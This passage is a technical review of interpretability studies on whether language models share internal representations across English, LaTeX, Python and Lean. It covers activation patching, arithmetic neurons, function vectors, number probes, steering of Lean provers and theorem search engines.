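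The published graph is for MiniMax M2.5, an open model with 62 layers. At each layer, Ng subtracted the average activation of all 36 texts and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. Notation mattered more than topic in the first ten layers, where the similarity between different topics in the same notation peaked above 0.6 and the similarity between versions of the same topic was below −0.2. The two curves crossed around layer 25. From about layer 27 to layer 33, a text was slightly more similar to a version of itself in another notation than to a text on a different topic in the same notation. After layer 52, notation again mattered more than topic.

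MiniMax M2.5 passed the stricter nearness test only narrowly, and only in about seven of its 62 layers. The margin was also small in Ng's companion experiment with eight human languages. In Qwen3.5-27B, the average similarity was 0.902 for the same topic in different languages and 0.891 for different topics in the same language.

Ng concludes that the middle layers represent meaning independently of notation, a much stronger claim than these margins support. Different topics in different notations had negative similarities throughout, which Ng takes as a sign that the model keeps meanings apart, but subtracting the overall average pushes the typical similarity below zero whatever the model does. Python and LaTeX also share variable letters such as m and v. Ng describes the 36 texts as a proof of concept, and the post gives no significance tests.

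### Is the divide between declarative and procedural text?

Ng's graph combines all three notations, so it cannot show whether English is closer to LaTeX than to Python. Yuan and Su found a large difference of this kind when they patched whole activations. The table shows how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, averaged over layers, with the range across the five models.

| Source and target | Overlap |
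|---|---|
| English into mathematical notation | 65–73% |
| English into Chinese | 27–50% |
| English into Python | 16–22% |
| Python into mathematical notation | 14–35% |

One explanation for the gap is that prose and mathematical notation are declarative, because they state what is true, whereas Python is procedural, because it gives steps for computing something. On this view, a model's representations differ more between declarative and procedural text than between natural and formal languages.

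The Chinese results don't fit this explanation well. English and Chinese prose are equally declarative, yet in every model an English activation disturbed Chinese text more than it disturbed mathematics. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the model predicts the next token from the last activation, and that token is usually a Chinese character in Chinese text and often a line break in Python. An English activation could make those tokens less likely no matter how much meaning the texts share. This cannot explain the whole gap, because Python activations disturbed mathematical notation far more than English activations did, although the target was the same in both cases.

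Python is also the only procedural form in the benchmark and the only programming language, so the experiment does not show which property matters. Separating them would require procedural English, such as a recipe, and declarative code, such as a database query.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from a training experiment on planning problems written in three forms. The prose version lists the steps of a task, how long each takes and which must come first, and asks for the shortest total time. The graph version gives the same facts as lists of numbered steps, and the Python version adds a function that calculates the answer. Prose and graphs both state facts and leave the method to the model, so if the declarative–procedural divide were decisive, training on graphs should reliably help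 with prose. Neither graph nor Python training reliably helped with prose across three model families and four training methods.

Graph training did help somewhat, however. A small Qwen model trained on graphs and then on prose solved 78% of the prose problems, compared with 70% after the same amount of training on prose alone. Performance after training is also only indirect evidence about activations.

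Fang, Thai and Lei (2026) give some support to the declarative side of the explanation in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*. They paired English proofs with proofs in symbolic logic. The symbolic proofs use lines such as `bird(tweety)` and are the closest thing to a formal proof language in any of these experiments. They averaged each proof's activations over its tokens and used CCA to find the 32 directions in the English activations that correlated most strongly with the symbolic ones. Strengthening these directions while five models reasoned in English raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11 percentage points on four sets of logic problems. Random directions, tested on one model, brought no consistent gain, and steering against the shared directions sharply reduced accuracy.

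So the directions affect reasoning in English but may not be a representation that English and symbolic logic share. A high CCA score, like a high CKA score, could come from a shared space or from separate representations joined by a learned translation. The paired proofs also share names such as "Tweety", and the directions respond most to names and properties. Shared words might explain why Fang and colleagues found strong alignment in the early layers, a dip in the middle and a recovery near the end. Yuan and Su's concept scores instead peaked in the early to middle layers.

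In *GeoMathCode*, Zhang, Dai and Freitas (2026) had newer models with 8 to 9 billion parameters solve geometry problems by alternating written reasoning with Python code that drew diagrams. They report that the activations for reasoning steps and code steps formed clearly separate groups. But they read the activations at a different marker for each kind of step, which could produce the separation by itself. The code also draws a diagram instead of restating the argument, so the result is weak evidence that models separate prose and Python versions of the same content.

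### Where Lean might fall

None of these experiments includes Lean or Isabelle, but the declarative–procedural distinction is familiar to users of proof assistants. *A Synthesis of the Procedural and Declarative Styles of Interactive Theorem Proving* (Wiedijk, 2012) describes a procedural proof as a sequence of tactics that transform the goal until nothing remains to prove. In a declarative proof, such as one in Isar, Isabelle's structured proof language, the user writes out the intermediate statements. A procedural proof passes through largely the same statements, but they appear only when the software runs the tactics.

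Lean allows both styles. Here are two proofs of the running example:

```
theorem even_of_even_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n := by
  rw [Nat.even_pow' two_ne_zero] at h
  exact h
```

```
theorem even_of_even_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n := by
  have h' : Even n := (Nat.even_pow' two_ne_zero).mp h
  exact h'
```

The first proof rewrites `h` with the general theorem on even powers, then uses `h` to finish. The reader has to work out that `h` is now a proof of `Even n`, which the second proof states explicitly. Both begin with the same theorem statement, which is declarative because it makes a claim without giving any steps.

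If Yuan and Su's explanation is right, a model's activations for the Lean statement should be closer to those for English and LaTeX than to those for Python. Activations for the tactic proof should be closer to those for Python, with the `have` version in between. This prediction could easily fail. If the gap comes from how code looks, even the bare statement should be closer to Python than to prose, because Lean statements have the keywords, colons and brackets of program code. A Lean statement is declarative and looks like code, and no text in Yuan and Su's benchmark combines these properties in the same way. Testing Lean statements could therefore help to show which property matters.

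## Do models compute with the same components in every notation?

The ten directions that Yuan and Su found describe where activations from different notations agree, but not which parts of the model produced those activations. A model could add two numbers with one set of components in a word problem and another in Python, and both sets could write the sum along the same direction. Finding out whether notations share components takes experiments on the components themselves.

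The relevant components are MLP neurons and attention heads. Each layer's MLP has thousands of neurons. A neuron computes a single number from the activation at one position, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each layer also has a few dozen attention heads, which each move different information between positions. Most of the experiments use arithmetic or single-word tasks because a one-token answer is easy to score.

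### Arithmetic neurons in symbols, prose and Python

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and their combined effect usually favours the right answer. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* whether a model uses the same neurons when a problem is written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. They tested three Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. These models have a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the answer is always one token.

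For each operation and format, they took problems that the model solved correctly and ranked the neurons in its later layers (from layer 16 of 32 in the largest model). The ranking relies on activation patching, one neuron at a time. They replaced a neuron's value at the last token with its value from a different problem, then measured how far probability moved from the right answer *r* to the other problem's answer *r′*:

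$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} + \frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}\right) - 1,$$

where *P* is the probability before the replacement and *P\** the probability after it. If *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and *r′* rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the effect is ½(2 + 3) − 1 = 1.5. With more than 14,000 neurons per layer in the largest model, doing this for all of them would take too long. Naganna and colleagues first estimated each neuron's effect from the slope of the output, and ran the exact test only on the 2,000 most promising neurons in each layer.

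They then looked for neurons that ranked near the top in all three formats. The three lists overlapped most when each contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the overlap shrank as the lists grew. So the models seem to have a small core of neurons that matter in all three formats, and others that matter more in one format than in another. For addition, the shared set in the largest model has 784 neurons.

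Two tests checked whether the model relies on the shared neurons for arithmetic. In the keep-only test, Naganna and colleagues left the shared neurons intact and replaced the value of each remaining late-layer neuron with its average over many problems. With roughly 100 to 500 neurons kept per layer, performance on addition and subtraction came close to the full model's, while multiplication and division improved more gradually as they kept more neurons. In the knockout test, they averaged out only the shared neurons, and performance dropped quickly. Averaging out the same number of random neurons had little effect.

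The keep-only scores are inflated. Zero on their scale is the performance of a model with all attention heads and MLP neurons set to their average activations, but the test left attention and the earlier layers intact, so these account for some of the recovered performance. Comparing the shared neurons with random ones avoids this problem, and the shared neurons consistently did better.

It is less clear whether a shared neuron has the same role in each notation. Naganna and colleagues labelled each neuron separately in each format, according to the patterns it responded to. In the largest model, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, averaged over the four operations, with 54% for addition and 20 to 25% for the others. This is well above the 1 to 5% expected from shuffled labels, and an exact match is a strict test because a neuron can have several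 labels. The average Jaccard overlap between the labels in two formats was 0.75. For multiplication, however, the overlap was 0.76 with the real labels and 0.57 with shuffled ones.

### Did the transfer repair the calculation or supply the answer?

The same model can do much better in one notation than in another. The table shows how many of 2,520 multiplications each model solved.

| Model | Symbols | Python | Word problems |
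|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in Python or as word problems but got wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' values at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90% when the values came from word problems, but the results from Python varied. Copying random neurons corrected almost no errors. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit for all three notations, and fails in one of them mainly because the circuit's neurons have the wrong values.

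A simpler explanation is that the copied values already contain the answer. In the largest model, a linear probe at the last token correctly identified the answer more than half the time from layer 19 onwards, in all three formats. The copied neurons are in layers 16 to 31, so most of them come after layer 19. Suppose these neurons make 391 a more likely output when the problem is 17 × 23 in Python. Copying their values into the symbolic version will make 391 more likely there too, even if the earlier layers process the problem incorrectly or use entirely different components for it. The neurons' labels support this explanation. For addition in symbols, about 79% of the labels describe the result, such as its range or its digits, and most of the rest describe the operands.

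A control with different operands could separate the two explanations. A researcher could insert the neurons' values from the Python version of 12 × 31 into the failed symbolic version of 17 × 23. If the model then writes 372, the product of 12 and 31, the neurons carried the answer. If it writes 391, the product of 17 and 23, they carried something more general that helped it multiply. Naganna and colleagues include mismatched operands, but they discuss results only for matching operands and for random neurons. Without the mismatched results, the 97% figure shows that late neurons can pass an answer from one notation to another, but not that the two notations share a calculation.

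The answer is also the same token, "391", in Python, prose and symbols, so it would be surprising if completely different neurons produced it. But a theorem's conclusion is "n is even" in English and `Even n` in Lean, and the neurons that help write one might be of little use for writing the other.

### Moving an intermediate result or an operation

*Arithmetic in the Wild* avoids the problem by transferring an intermediate result instead of the final answer. Besides inserting activations from sums into questions about months, the researchers took activations from "What is six months after August?" and inserted them into a plain sum such as "a+b=". If the activations had contained the final answer, the model should have become more likely to write "February". Instead it tended to write 14, the sum of 6 and August's position in the year, and the insertion never made any month more likely.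 The model had turned the English question into an addition problem and solved that first.

The addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account by the interpretability company involved in the study, explains that the model represents a number by several remainders at once. For 6 + 8, separate groups of neurons compute the sum's remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. To change the month by steering these remainders, the researchers had to strengthen them to about ten times their natural level, so the model probably uses other information as well.

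Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested whether an operation could be transferred between the numbers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p. The tasks included naming the next or the previous item. For the number 3, Shan subtracted Qwen2.5-7B's activation for "next" from its activation for "previous", then added the difference while the model was naming the letter after i. If the difference means "previous instead of next", the model's answer should shift from j, the correct letter, towards h. Copying the number task's answer would not produce h, because the number before 3 is 2.

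On average, the intervention moved the model 55% of the way from the old answer to the new one. Random directions of the same size moved it about 3%, but differences taken from the wrong pair of operations still moved it 29%. Shan made the change in layers 20 and 21, just before the point where patching began to transfer whole answers. The difference might also represent "two places earlier", which describes the answer rather than the operation.

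This was the only one of 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations that passed in both halves of the experiment. Many of the others were never tested because the model couldn't do the tasks reliably enough. So an operation can sometimes transfer between two kinds of symbol, but one success in 36 is weak evidence for a general mechanism.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

For tasks with words, the clearest evidence against a common mechanism comes from *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), which examines how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, after "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", the model should continue with "dirty". The study covers seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each appears as open questions in English, open questions in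 French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The researchers ran 50 prompts for each relation and format, 1,050 in total, on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

Opiełka and colleagues selected attention heads in two ways. To find heads that drive the task, they corrupted the examples in a prompt, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from intact prompts. The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that did most to restore the right answer. They also used RSA to find heads whose outputs are similar for the same relation, whatever the format. The concept vector is the sum of these heads' outputs.

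In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but for the same relation, vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation and to a lesser extent by format. Function vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues had the model write out the chosen word instead of its letter, so the letter answers normally used in multiple-choice prompts probably don't fully explain the split.

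The two methods also selected largely different heads. The table shows how many heads the two lists shared when each contained the top 5, 20, 50 or 100. The last column gives the expected overlap between two random lists of 100, given each model's total number of heads.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
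| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

In every model, the strongest heads differ between the lists. The longer lists overlap about three to seven times as much as chance would predict, so the separation is not complete. But few heads measurably affect the answer, so the lower ranks of the first list are less meaningful.

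Opiełka and colleagues compared how well the vectors steer by mixing two tasks in one prompt, with three examples of a relation such as opposites followed by two English-to-French translations. Llama 3.1 70B normally continued with a translation. Given "salty", it assigned a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French "salé" and 2% to "sweet". Adding a function vector for opposites from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French prompts instead made the beginnings of French opposites such as "sucré" more likely, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from English, French and multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, respectively.

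Across all the tasks, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but more consistent effects when the formats differed. They did almost nothing without examples in the prompt. Apparently they can strengthen a task the model has already recognised but can't make it start one.

### Vectors at right angles can do the same job

Some of Opiełka and colleagues' results are evidence against the model having separate mechanisms for open and multiple-choice questions. They also inserted head outputs from one format into spoiled prompts of another. In Llama 3.1 70B, the best single head from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to an open English question by 0.23, about as much as the best head from open English prompts did for French ones (0.22). The most effective heads were again mostly function-vector heads and never concept-vector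 heads. Inserting outputs into multiple-choice prompts had hardly any effect (0.01 to 0.02), perhaps because the right letter depends on how that prompt orders its options.

A function vector can work in another format even when it is nearly at right angles to that format's own vector, because later layers can respond to several directions in the same way. For example, a neuron that adds the first two numbers of an activation gives the same result for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles.

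Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found much more transfer between formats. The experiment tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks, each with eight templates, from "The opposite of X is" to the code-like "antonym(X) =". Nadaf built function vectors differently, by subtracting the average activation for prompts without examples from the average for prompts with them. In base Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for opposites reached 74% accuracy both on their own template and on the other seven. For English-to-Spanish translation, accuracy fell from 83% on the vector's own template to 66% on the others. Overall, vectors did about as well on a different style of template as on another template of the same style.

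Cosine similarity between the vectors hardly helped predict which transfers would work. It explained at most 1.1% of the variation in accuracy beyond what the task explained.

The function vectors are also unlikely to contain the answers themselves, because the same vector works for many different words. In one Llama model, adding a vector at layer 4 produced the right capital city 88% of the time. When the model processed the question without the vector, the right capital was among the logit lens's top ten predictions in at most 6% of cases at any layer.

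Nadaf's results don't contradict those of Opiełka and colleagues, because all eight templates ask for the answer itself rather than using multiple choice. The results suggest that switching from prose to code-like symbols may matter less than switching to a different kind of question. Translating a theorem into Lean changes both the notation and the form of the answer.

### Numbers that a model represents but cannot compare

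A model can also fail to use information that a probe finds in its activations. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?". Models could compare two numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation. When one was in scientific notation and the other in ordinary digits, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 50 and 70%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1, a more capable model from 2025, scored 94%.

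Yet the open models' activations encoded the sizes of the numbers. A linear probe trained on Mistral-7B's activations for both notations predicted a number's logarithm, with a typical error of about 2.3% in the number itself. The typical error was 19% on numbers in scientific papers. A second probe, trained to identify the larger number from the activation at the end of the question, was right 94 to 99% of the time in every open model.

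A probe trained on both notations can combine a separate direction for size from each, much as averaging can combine separate directions for English and Python. The first probe's accuracy therefore does not show that the notations share one direction. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the probe on ordinary decimals alone and tested it on scientific notation, it explained only 56% of the variation in size. When they trained it on scientific notation and tested it on decimals, it explained 34%. These results suggest that the two notations share some, but far from all, of their representation of size.

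Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found a similar mixture for digits and number words. In BERT, an early language model, "3" and "three" were in separate regions, but the numbers 1 to 9 were arranged in much the same way in each. In a version of Qwen2.5 trained on mathematics, odd and even numbers separated along the same direction in both formats. This looks like the evenness feature that the running example needs, but the test sentences name the property, as in "The set of odd numbers includes three", so the model could have carried "odd" over from earlier in the sentence rather than worked it out from the number.

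The contrast between 50 to 70% and 94 to 99% also overstates how much information the models in Yuchi and colleagues' experiment encoded but didn't use in their answers. The probe was trained on 8,000 comparisons, while the models had one example in their prompt. Llama-2 copied the position of the right answer in that example, and some other models did so to a lesser extent. More examples helped, and when Yuchi and colleagues trained the models themselves on the 8,000 comparisons, average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%.

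They then added the probe's error to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{text}} + \beta L_{\text{probe}},$$

with β = 0.02. The first term rewards writing the right number, and the second rewards activations from which the probe can tell which number is larger.

| Model | Probe | One example | After training | With probe term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
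| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The probe term raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%. One model accounts for much of this, and without it the average gain is 1.9 points. Llama-3.1's accuracy fell slightly. Yuchi and colleagues take the result as evidence that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. But the probe's label is the answer to the question, so the term may have helped simply by training the model on the same answer twice. The researchers point out that they never changed the representations while a model was answering, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe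 detects.

### Reading, calculating and answering

Much of this evidence is consistent with notation mattering most when a model reads a problem and when it writes the answer, and least in between. *All for One* (2025) describes the reading stage for bare sums. Attention carries the numbers to the last token in a few middle layers, and the calculation takes place at that token. Naganna and colleagues report that the attention connections that are enough for such sums are not enough for word problems and code. A model therefore seems to need other components to extract the same numbers from a longer text, even if it then adds them with the same neurons.

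Different ways of reading can still lead to a common intermediate form. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) separated setting up a word problem from working out the result. When Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models had to answer without writing out steps, they failed mostly at the arithmetic. Patching showed that a model forms an abstract version of the problem before it calculates, and that this version can be moved from one problem to another.

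A model can also calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* took activations from questions about months that Llama had answered wrongly and inserted them into plain sums. In 63% of these tests, the model then wrote the correct sum, so it had often added correctly but failed to turn the number back into a month. Writing valid Lean is a much harder version of this last step, so a model could represent a theorem the same way in two notations and still translate it badly between them.

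The concept vectors are a format-independent representation, but they may have little to do with how the model produces its answers. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may recognise the task and pass it on to the function-vector heads, which carry it out. Alternatively, they may belong to a backup circuit that normally has no effect. Removing heads could help to decide between these explanations. If the model relies on the concept-vector heads to recognise the task, it should perform worse without them. If they are only a backup, performance should drop only when the function-vector heads are removed too.

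## What has been found inside models that read and write Lean?

There is very little direct evidence about formal languages. The most useful study would compare a model's activations for the same theorems in English, LaTeX and Lean or Isabelle. A brief search of arXiv found no such study, but it used only two queries, one about hidden representations of informal and Lean statements and one about the interpretability of Lean provers from June 2025 onwards. Neither query was about Isabelle, so a study may still exist.

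The closest evidence comes from an experiment that steered Lean provers with a direction taken from English reasoning, and from search engines that find Lean theorems for an English query.

### Steering Lean provers with English reasoning

Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, studied three models with 7 billion parameters that write Lean proofs. They used pairs of prompts from Lean-STaR, a dataset that adds English reasoning to Lean proof steps. For the running example, a pair might look like this, where `--` marks a comment that Lean ignores:

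```
rw [Nat.even_pow' two_ne_zero] at h
```

```
-- A positive power is even only if its base is, so rewrite h.
rw [Nat.even_pow' two_ne_zero] at h
```

From a sample of 10,000, they kept about 7,400 pairs in which the model answered the two prompts with different valid steps. Their steering direction is the average last-token activation for the prompts with English minus the average for those without.

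While the model wrote new proofs, the researchers added 0.8 times this direction to its activations at two layers. To choose the layers, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations for the two prompts in each pair. The similarity was close to 1 in the early layers, then fell and had several local minima. The added English seemed to matter most near these minima, so they picked layers 22 and 25 in InternLM2-7B and layers 24 and 25 in Llemma-7B.

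The models were tested on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, and on the 657 Lean problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university competition.

| Model | miniF2F | miniF2F, steered | PutnamBench | PutnamBench, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | 26.6% | 28.1% | not reported | not reported |
| InternLM2-7B | 28.7% | 32.4% | 4 | 4 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 48.2% | 66.4% | 6 | 7 |

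These small models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models prove far more, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Most of the differences are also small. Llemma's gain is about four problems, and the gain on PutnamBench is one.

StepProver's gain on miniF2F is much larger, but its exact size is unclear. Kirtania and Iyer report 162 proofs with steering and 117 without. But their breakdown by proof length adds up to 128 without steering, which would reduce the gain from 45 problems to 34.

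The choice of layers made little difference. In a separate test with another search method, StepProver solved 49.5% of miniF2F when Kirtania and Iyer steered early layers, 50.8% for middle layers and 51.6% for late ones. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is about five problems, which is too small to support their interpretation that the direction mainly affects late layers. They also report that random directions did not explain the improvement.

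### What the direction represents

The experiment shows that English reasoning affects a model's Lean output through an identifiable direction. When the researchers added this direction, StepProver wrote English comments between its Lean steps and proved theorems it had not proved before.

This does not show that a theorem has one representation in both languages, because the prompts in each pair were not translations of each other. Both contained the same Lean step, and one also contained English. Suppose an activation is again a sum, with one part for the mathematics and another for the presence of English reasoning. The mathematical part is the same in both prompts, so subtracting the averages leaves only the English part, whether the model represents the mathematics in a shared form or separately for each notation. Real activations don't split this neatly, but averaging over thousands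 of different steps removes most of what is specific to any one subject, such as evenness or primes.

The direction may simply represent something like "explain the next step before writing it". Some of the steered model's comments were wrong, yet the Lean proofs were correct, so Kirtania and Iyer suggest that steering does more than add useful English. Alternatively, writing any comment may give the model more tokens to compute with, or lead it to try different proofs.

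They also tested the direction in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. StepProver proved one of 412 Rocq problems with steering and none without it. The one it proved was that any composite number *n* can be written as *xy* + *yz* + *zx* + 1 with positive integers *x*, *y* and *z*. If *n* = *ab*, with *a* and *b* greater than 1, then *x* = *a* − 1, *y* = *b* − 1 and *z* = 1 work.

Because the direction came from Lean data, Kirtania and Iyer suggest that it captures ways of reasoning that apply across formal languages. One extra proof is weak evidence for this. A direction that leads the model to write comments could also help in any language that allows them, and the Rocq proof has a comment before nearly every step.

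### Matching papers with Lean through English summaries

Embedding models turn a text into a single vector and are trained to give related texts similar vectors. Many are adapted language models that use the activation at the last token as the vector. A search engine stores a vector for each theorem in a library and returns the theorems whose vectors are most similar to the query's.

Kurgan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TheoremGraph*, used an embedding model to match 11.7 million theorems and similar statements from mathematical papers with about 386,000 Lean declarations. A language model wrote a short English summary of each statement, which they call a slogan, and they embedded the slogans rather than the original LaTeX or Lean. For the running example, both slogans might be "A natural number whose square is even is itself even". The similarity scores therefore compare English with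 English. They depend on how well a model can summarise both notations, and provide little evidence about whether it represents the originals alike.

They tested the matching on blueprints, which are LaTeX documents whose authors link each informal statement to its Lean version. The table shows how often a search from one side of a link found the other. The last row uses BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query.

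| Search | Candidates | Partner ranked first | Partner in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to informal | 11.7 million | 43.5% | 69.9% |
| Informal to Lean | 36,708 | 42.6% | 71.7% |
| Informal to Lean, by shared words | 36,708 | 31.3% | 61.0% |

The success rates for the two directions are similar but not comparable, because the search from Lean had about 320 times as many candidates. In 187 of that search's apparent failures, the top result was a different statement with a similarity of at least 0.85, and a language model judged 65% of these to be valid matches. BM25's score shows that much of the success comes from words the slogans share.

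Kurgan and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 to classify about 100,000 of the closest pairs. It labeled a pair exact if a mathematician could cite one statement in place of the other, and inexact if, for example, one was a special case of the other.

| Cosine similarity | Pairs | Exact | Inexact | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95–1.00 | 676 | 42.9% | 53.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.90–0.95 | 6,644 | 20.9% | 64.9% | 14.2% |
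| 0.85–0.90 | 26,755 | 6.9% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| 0.80–0.85 | 66,537 | 1.9% | 35.6% | 62.6% |

Even above 0.95, fewer than half of the pairs were exact. A human expert checked ten pairs that had a similarity above 0.9 and that another language model had accepted as matches, and judged five exact, two inexact and three wrong. In one wrong pair, with a similarity of 0.920, the paper's theorem was about graphs that may contain loops (edges from a point to itself), which Lean's definition rules out. In another, with a similarity of 0.928, the lemma printed in the paper had two exponents swapped, while the Lean theorem had them right.

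A short summary can easily leave out such details. The embedding model may have represented the slogans accurately but given different theorems similar vectors because the slogans omitted what distinguished them.

Some verdicts also depend on what counts as the same statement. GPT-5.4 rejected a pair with a similarity of 0.90 in which the Lean theorem is "if *a* ≠ *b* then *b* ≠ *a*" and the paper's statement is "if *a* = *b* then *b* = *a*". Each is the contrapositive of the other with the variables swapped, so the two would count as the same statement under Li and colleagues' definition but not under Yu and colleagues'.

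### Searching raw Lean in English

Lu, Emond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lean Finder* that other search engines for Lean also rely mainly on English translations. Translation would seem unnecessary if embedding models already gave an English theorem and its raw Lean version very similar vectors.

In *A Semantic Search Engine for Mathlib4*, which describes the first version of LeanSearch, Gao, Ju and colleagues (2024) measured how much translation helps. They wrote 50 queries in four styles and searched Mathlib's theorems as raw Lean, as English translations by GPT-3.5, and as both together. Their score, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct theorems appear nearer the top of the first 20 results. If a query has one correct theorem, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.63 when second and 0.5 when third. The table gives the results for E5-mistral-7b, the best of the embedding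 models they tested.

| Query | Number | Raw Lean | English translation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| LaTeX | 15 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Theorem name | 7 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Lean | 10 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of similarity between raw notations, though it uses few queries and an old model. English queries worked better on English text and Lean queries on raw Lean, so notation affected the vectors. LaTeX queries did about equally well on both, perhaps helped by symbols that LaTeX and Lean share. In one example, the printed LaTeX query and the Lean query are both (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p).

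Still, a score of 0.58 means that the model often placed an English query close to the right theorem in raw Lean. BM25 scored 0 on the same task, which suggests that the embedding model used more than shared words. But BM25 also scored only 0.12 when the queries were in Lean, so it was a poor baseline here.

Searching a collection in one notation is also an easier test of nearness than searching a mixed collection, because the right Lean theorem is never ranked against unrelated theorems in English. If every Lean vector contains the same notation part, that part adds the same amount to each dot product with the query, so it doesn't change a ranking by dot product, however far the Lean vectors lie from the English ones.

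The translation may have helped English queries partly by adding information that the Lean statements lacked, not only by changing the notation. GPT-3.5 received related definitions and any documentation along with each Lean statement, and it gave each theorem an informal name. Mathlib's name for Cauchy's mean value theorem is `exists_ratio_deriv_eq_ratio_slope`, so a search for "Cauchy" has little to match in the code.

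### Newer embedding models

More recent results suggest that raw Lean is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. Kurgan and colleagues tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose embedding model, on 810 queries in six styles. Replacing each declaration's English slogan with its Lean name, signature and dependencies raised nDCG over the first ten results from 0.467 to 0.558.

Some queries were written in Lean or as nicknames, and the search also matched names directly and used a language model to rewrite queries, so the result doesn't mean that the model matches English with Lean better than English with English. The largest improvements over the original system were for definitions and structures, which people often look up by name. When the researchers combined the slogans with the Lean text and all their other search methods, the system found slightly fewer theorems than it had with slogans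 alone.

*LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced those 810 queries and used the same embedding model. The system translates Mathlib into English in dependency order, so that a theorem's translation can draw on translations of the definitions it uses. It then embeds the English together with the Lean signature. The table compares it with Lean Finder, which searches raw Lean statements. The LeanSearch v2 scores were measured without its second model, which reorders the results.

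| Query | LeanSearch v2 | Lean Finder |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 0.504 | 0.607 |
| LaTeX | 0.508 | 0.551 |
| Plain English | 0.531 | 0.528 |

LeanSearch v2 did almost equally well with queries in all three notations, but this is weak evidence of a shared representation. Each entry it searches contains both English and Lean, so every query could match text in a similar notation. Lean Finder is a better test because its entries contain only Lean. Its English queries did only modestly worse than its Lean queries.

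### Training English and Lean to match

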